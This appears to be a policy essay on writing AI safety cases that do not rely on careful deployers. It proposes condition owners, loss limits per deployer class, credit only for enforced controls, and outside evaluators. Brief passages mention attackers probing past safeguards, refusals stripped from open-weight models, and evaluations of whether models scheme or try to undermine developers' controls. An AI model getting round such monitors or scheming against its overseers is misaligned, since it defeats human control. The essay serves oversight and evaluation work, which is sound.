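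An authority could collect useful compliance data by inspecting randomly chosen deployers. An inspector could ask each one for the log from a particular day and ask it to show what the reviewer did about the last alert. Incident reports are a poorer measure because the most careful companies may well report the most incidents.

### Where the engineering comparison breaks down

Although a safety case is supposed to cover a stated use in a stated setting, Habli and colleagues observe that research on frontier AI mostly examines a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any particular deployment. A general-purpose model resembles the chip because, by definition, its maker created it without considering the final system in detail. But the chip maker can list its assumptions as quantities that the carmaker can measure, such as a restart time. An AI developer's list would contain items like "a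 competent person reviews important actions", and which actions are important differs between a hospital and a furniture shop.

Failure rates don't transfer well either. An avionics company can find out how often a chip fails in a given configuration, but an AI developer can't do the same for every customer, since the agent in Voroshilov's experiment broke different rules depending on the firm's client records. The developer may also update the model while the customer is using it, whereas a carmaker can keep buying the chip it tested.

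Habli and colleagues go further and object that descriptions of dangerous capabilities already include facts about society. A model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon does harm only if some non-expert wants to make one and can get the materials. This is correct, but it is only a limited problem for an argument from incapability. The developer can assume that such a person exists without evidence from deployers, because that assumption makes the case harder to pass. Favourable assumptions, such as that a customer supervises the model well, do need that evidence.

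AI systems also differ from ordinary machines in who buys and misuses them. A carmaker employs safety engineers and has strong reasons to check a brake component, while many AI customers have nobody who could confirm a technical assumption. Drivers who misuse a lane-keeping system are mostly inattentive, but attackers on AI systems try a hundred variations until one works, so last year's observations may not predict what they will do next. People also misuse ordinary machines deliberately, but someone who removes the guard from a paper cutter alters only that machine, while someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can give the altered version to everyone.

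The comparison is much stronger for a single, narrow use. If RobotCorp lets one product team use a coding agent on one kind of software, it can write down what the agent may open, who checks the code and what the robot does if a fault gets through. An engineer can test each of these. A chip maker can also refuse to support a product if it learns that the customer hasn't confirmed the chip maker's assumptions, and an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can likewise close a customer's account.

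## How safety cases could be rewritten for careless or absent deployers

A developer can write a safety case that depends less on its customers being careful, which it can't guarantee. Six changes would help. Engineers in older industries already update safety cases after release, and AI developers already narrow some releases when they can't show that a wider one is safe. The other four changes combine published ideas about AI, cars and machinery and apply them to deployers whom nobody supervises. Under these four, the developer would list every deployment condition and who is responsible for it, argue separately for each class of deployer, count only controls that are on by default or that it enforces itself, and test the system without the deployer's controls.

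### Give every condition an owner

Suppose the safety case for a bookkeeping agent assumes that somebody in the customer's office checks payments before they go out. The developer would write down this condition and who is responsible for it, perhaps the customer's finance manager. The developer would also record the evidence that the condition holds, such as a drill with a fake invoice, and the event that would prompt a review, such as the finance manager's departure.

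Parts of this list already exist. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give customers a list of assumptions and duties, as chip makers do for carmakers, and Anthropic has named an event that would make it reconsider its claim about governments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to assign owners. Its method for assessing an organisation's AI system includes a table of what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities are each responsible for at each stage of the system's life. It also includes interview questions to find out whether each group did its part.

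The list takes staff time and grows with every new use of the system. It also achieves nothing if the owner of a condition has never heard of it. The developer could ask the finance manager to accept the condition before switching on payments. If nobody accepts a condition, the developer becomes its owner and must either meet it with its own controls or give up the claim that depends on it.

### Count every class of deployer against one limit

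A bank with a security team and a three-person shop may use the same agent, but a single argument about supervision can't describe both accurately. The developer could group deployers by what protects them, estimate the harm for each group, and combine the results:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

L is the average expected loss per 1,000 tasks, each w is a group's share of all tasks, and each numbered L is that group's expected loss. In an invented example, large firms account for 60% of tasks and lose $10 per 1,000 tasks, while small firms account for 40% and lose $100. The average is $46. If the limit is $30, the case fails, although a case covering only large firms would pass. The developer must cut the small firms' loss to $60 or stop selling to some of them.

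All groups should count against the same limit. If each had its own limit on total harm, a developer could split a group that was over the limit into two groups that were each under it. But an average across groups can hide severe harm to one of them, so the developer should also publish each group's figure.

Anthropic's August report separates use inside the company from use outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. The synthesis goes further by dividing outside deployers by how well they supervise the system.

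This requires data on customers that many developers may not have. A developer that can't tell which group a customer belongs to should count that customer in the worst group. For deliberate misuse, the weights have to be shares of attempts, as in the earlier model, which are much harder to estimate.

### Give credit only for controls that are on

Under this rule, advice to customers gets no credit. A control gets full credit if the developer enforces it, as with a classifier on its own servers. A control that is on by default gets credit for the share of use in which customers leave it on. For example, a checker that stops 80% of harmful actions when it is on, and is on for 70% of use, stops 56% overall, or less if the firms that switch it off are careless in other ways too.

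The idea follows the ranking in machine safety, and Claude Code's auto mode is an existing example.

Enforced controls cost the developer money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing. The figure may not apply to the monitoring of customers' agents, but an extra cost of that size would tempt developers to leave the checking to their customers.

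A shared default can also fail for everyone at once, as the filters for Anthropic's contractors did, whereas a careless office manager usually affects one office. No default can include information that only the customer has, such as which clients have agreed to receive marketing. The agent could ask for this information during set-up and refuse to send bulk email until it has it.

### Test the system without the deployer

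A developer that sells access to an agent could run a milder version of the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model. It would give the agent vague instructions, broad permissions and a supervisor who approves everything, then measure the damage. The developer would leave on the controls it enforces itself, because a careless customer can't remove them.

Comparing the result with a test under careful supervision shows how much the safety case depends on customers. If the expected loss per customer is $900 without supervision and $850 with it, customers' habits matter little. If the figures are $4,000 and $400, the case depends almost entirely on customers supervising the system carefully.

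The main objection is that few customers are careless in every way, so a developer that assumes this of all customers may block a useful product. Suppose half of customers give vague instructions, half grant broad permissions and half approve everything. If these habits were independent, only one customer in eight would have all three. The habits are probably correlated, but even then the share with all three can't exceed half.

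Strict controls also burden careful users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that systems tuned to catch more bad behaviour often refuse harmless requests and respond more slowly.

How cautious a developer should be depends on the harm. For a biological attack, it is sensible to make a pessimistic assumption about deployers because one failure could kill a great many people. An office agent's mistakes are mostly smaller and more frequent, so the developer can start from the unsupervised result and add credit for any precautions it has measured customers taking. It should publish both figures so readers can see how much of the claimed safety comes from each.

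### Update the case after release

Feakins and colleagues recommend revising a safety case throughout a system's life. This would help avoid what a critic in 2008 called "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit on a shelf after approval.

Releasing a model in stages gives the developer evidence for updating the safety case. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with a small group of outside users under strict monitoring, then adding verified business customers, researchers and finally the public. The developer uses what it learns about use and risk at each stage to inform the next.

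Evidence that appears after a model's release can make a large difference to its safety case. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a weak survey about use of the model. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An updated safety case could use that evidence in place of the survey.

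An absence of reports is easy to overrate, though. If a developer has heard of no accidents of a certain kind, it can calculate an upper limit on how often they happen:

f_max ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Here n is the total months of use across all customers, and d is the chance that somebody reports a given accident. The limit holds with 95% confidence if accidents are independent. With 3,000 months of use and perfect reporting, the limit is about one accident in 1,000 months. If customers report only one accident in ten, it rises to about one in 100 months. The developer could estimate d by searching a sample of logs for accidents and calculating what fraction of them customers had reported.

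Updating a safety case takes staff and stored records, and for rare catastrophes the data may come too late. A developer can't wait for several disasters before estimating how often they happen. It can count near misses, such as dangerous actions that a checker blocked, but these may be a poor guide to the actions the checker fails to catch.

Reviews can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A delay of almost four months leaves much less time to respond to an early warning, so any rule that triggers a review also needs a deadline for completing it.

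### Narrow the release when the argument fails

A safety case can't protect anyone if the developer releases the system regardless of what the case shows. The developer should decide in advance what it will do if evidence for a condition is missing. It can sometimes avoid turning customers away by removing a tool, limiting how many people an agent may email, or offering a version that can read records but not change them.

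Anthropic limited the release of Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar arrangement in which verified medical researchers get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. It suggests that developers could require such users to follow good security practices, so that outsiders don't gain access to the model through them.

With a narrow release, the developer loses sales, and customers who would have used the system safely miss out on its benefits. Narrow releases also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to prove that they are careful.

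A small firm that can't buy the full agent may also turn to a competitor's, or to a downloaded model with no developer-run controls. The developer's safety case then improves, but the firm is no safer. This objection is much weaker if the alternative is less capable, because switching to it could reduce the harm. To find out, the developer could ask the customers it turned away what they used instead.

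### A claim for small firms, before and after

An invented developer sells an office agent to firms with fewer than 50 staff. The agent reads client records, sends emails, deletes old files and pays invoices. The developer considers an average loss of up to $1,000 per firm a year from the agent's mistakes acceptable. Its original safety claim reads:

> The agent is acceptably safe for small firms. Customers give it only the access it needs, a member of staff approves each important action, and customers check its logs and report problems.

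The developer expects four harmful attempts a year at each firm, each costing $1,000 if it succeeds. If staff stop 90% of them, the expected loss is $400 a year and the claim holds. If nobody checks, the expected loss is $4,000.

To fix this, the developer has to change the product as well as the wording. The agent's new standard version can't pay invoices, delete files or email more than 20 people a day. In a three-month pilot with 200 firms, the agent made 125 harmful attempts, or 2.5 per firm a year. If attempts are independent, the true rate could be as high as about three, so the developer uses three. Now that the agent can do less, each attempt would cost an average of $500, or $1,500 per firm a year.

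A checker on the developer's servers also reviews the agent's actions and is on by default. Suppose it stops 46% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's checker did with vague requests in November. The expected loss is then $810. Firms can switch the checker off, and if a share x of them does so, the average loss is:

L = 810(1 − x) + 1,500x = 810 + 690x

This exceeds $1,000 when x is above about 27%. The developer therefore writes:

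> For firms with fewer than 50 staff that use the standard version, the agent's mistakes will cause an average loss of at most $1,000 per firm a year, even if nobody at the firm limits its access, approves its actions or reads its logs. The claim covers reading records and sending emails to at most 20 people a day, but not payments, deletions or deliberate misuse. It lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the checker, or if more than a quarter of firms switch the checker off.

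| Condition | Owner | Evidence needed | Trigger for review | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay, delete or email more than 20 people a day | Developer | Outside testers try to get past the limits and fail | A tester succeeds, or the agent's tools change | Do not release this version |
| The checker stops at least 46% of harmful actions when instructions are vague | Developer | Tests on realistic small-firm records | A new model or checker | Give the checker no credit; the loss is then $1,500, so offer only a read-only version with its own estimate |
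| At most a quarter of firms switch the checker off | Developer | Settings stored on its servers | The share reaches 20% | Remove the switch |
| At most three harmful attempts per firm a year, costing $500 each on average | Developer | A pilot with randomly chosen firms that agree to share logs and repair costs | Either figure rises above the estimate | Keep the agent in the pilot |
| For firms that want payments: staff reject false invoices | A named person at the firm | Drills with harmless fake invoices | The person leaves, or six months pass without a drill | Keep payments switched off |

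Only the condition on payments depends on the firm being careful, and the developer does not count on that care until a drill has measured it. Before allowing payments, the developer would also have to make a separate claim about them and decide how many fake invoices staff must reject.

Because the new claim is about an average, it can hold even when some firms suffer ruinous losses. One firm in 100 losing $50,000 adds only $500 to the average. The developer should therefore set a second limit, on how many firms lose more than they could survive. The safer agent is also less useful, because a firm that bought it mainly to pay invoices now has to pass drills first.

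### Evidence that does not require reading customers' files

A developer that wants evidence about its customers may have to intrude on them. An accountancy firm, for example, must keep its clients' affairs confidential, so it may not be free to share an agent's logs with anyone. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that where users handle sensitive or classified information, controlling access may be more appropriate than detailed monitoring.

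The table for small firms shows that much of the evidence can come from elsewhere. Settings are stored on the developer's servers, outside testers can attack the agent using invented data, and a drill can show whether staff reject a fake invoice, so no one needs to see a real one. Only the pilot needs detailed logs, and those come from firms that have agreed to share them.

The developer can also check a random sample of customers instead of all of them. If about 90% of customers meet a condition, a random sample of 200 will measure the share to within roughly four percentage points, whether the developer has 10,000 customers or a million. Refusals create more uncertainty than the sample size does. If 30% of the chosen customers refuse and 90% of the rest comply, the true share could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. To limit refusals, the developer could make occasional random checks a condition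 of using high-risk features such as payments. Customers who object could still use the standard version.

### Whether safety cases give false assurance

Some critics doubt that a better-written safety case would help at all. According to Buhl and colleagues, they argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very difficult to write and review. A list of owners and triggers doesn't solve this, since a company can fill in every row without changing the system. Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety".

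Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone assigned to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes how a company should write one, but a company with a launch date still has a reason to start from the conclusion that its model is safe.

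One possible remedy is to have another team argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers also consider this kind of argument, which they called a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally supposed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections are a reason to test the idea before relying on it, though a team told to find faults could still be useful.

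METR, an outside reviewer, found two errors in Anthropic's February argument about automated research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR could find these errors because Anthropic had written the argument down.

Researchers could test the safety case method by planting the same faults in several invented AI systems. Some reviewers would receive a safety case for each system, and others only the raw evidence. If the reviewers with safety cases found fewer faults, or were more confident without finding more, the result would strongly support the method's critics.

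### Preparing society for misuse

Another view is that somebody will always deploy AI carelessly or maliciously, so society should prepare for the harm instead of relying on every deployer to be careful. The Frontier Model Forum lists ways developers could help. For biological threats, they could support monitoring wastewater for pathogens, better protective equipment, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, they could support tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

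Such measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including a downloaded one. Their effect also fits into the earlier model of misuse, in which the case failed once about 6% of attempts avoided the safeguards. If better defences halved the damage from every successful attempt, the uplift would be:

U(s) = 25 + 425s

With the same threshold of 100 units, the case would now hold until about 18% of attempts avoided the safeguards. Society's preparations can therefore make up for some carelessness by deployers.

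But a developer that takes credit for better defences relies on another condition it doesn't control. It would have to name who runs the DNA screening, show how many suppliers take part, and review the safety case if one of them stops. Defences also take time to build, and somebody else may have to pay for them. They do little for a small firm whose agent emails confidential records to the wrong client. The best preparation for that firm is to give the agent fewer permissions and keep a good backup.

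OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for careful deployers as well as preparation. It argues that defenders have a brief advantage in cybersecurity and should get advanced AI while that advantage lasts. It also asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a law could make specific parties responsible for meeting some deployment conditions, but a safety case would still need evidence that those parties comply.

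### Who would check the conditions

After leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for slower development, several companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the company as saying that it can require METR to redact narrow categories of information, including customer data. METR could probably still publish totals, such as how many customers had switched off a control, but it might not be able to describe what went wrong at a particular customer.

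Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The Accenture partnership comes closest to examining customers' practices, because Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI and will draw on that experience. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as attacking and evaluating models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The list doesn't include inspecting how businesses supervise an agent. Accenture might also find it awkward to criticise deployments it had helped set up.

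OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company describing their initial scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months assessing whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls.

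Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can publish results only about released models, the ones customers use, but it will judge OpenAI's tests and not the customers. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of what its chief executive had promised.

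These arrangements therefore don't cover customers' practices. Starting with developers' own practices was reasonable after the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends continuously assessing how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents and whether their models are aligned. OpenAI's plans for safety cases also concern an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and proposes guidelines for training runs.

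Still, the argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies also applies to their customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. When a customer runs an agent, some of those procedures are the customer's.

Evaluators inside a developer could already check part of this by comparing the developer's claims about its customers with its records of settings, closed accounts and reported incidents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo has claims about scheming in mind, but an evaluator could also test the claim that at most a quarter of firms switch off a checker.

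Somebody has to contact customers to learn about practices that leave no trace on the developer's servers. Kim and colleagues tried their assessment method on a large private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found early evidence that it is usable and uncovers problems specific to each system. Both organisations were much better placed to take part than a firm with ten staff would be. A firm that small would need something as short as a drill.

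It is also unclear who would pay. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, even inside AI companies. Developers who pay for checks on their customers have an interest in favorable results, and small firms are unlikely to pay for checks themselves.

An independent auditor could draw a random sample from the developer's customer list, run the drills and report only the totals. Customers would have less reason to refuse, because the developer would not learn who had failed. But the developer could correct only its estimate for the whole group, not switch off payments at the firms that had paid the fake invoices.
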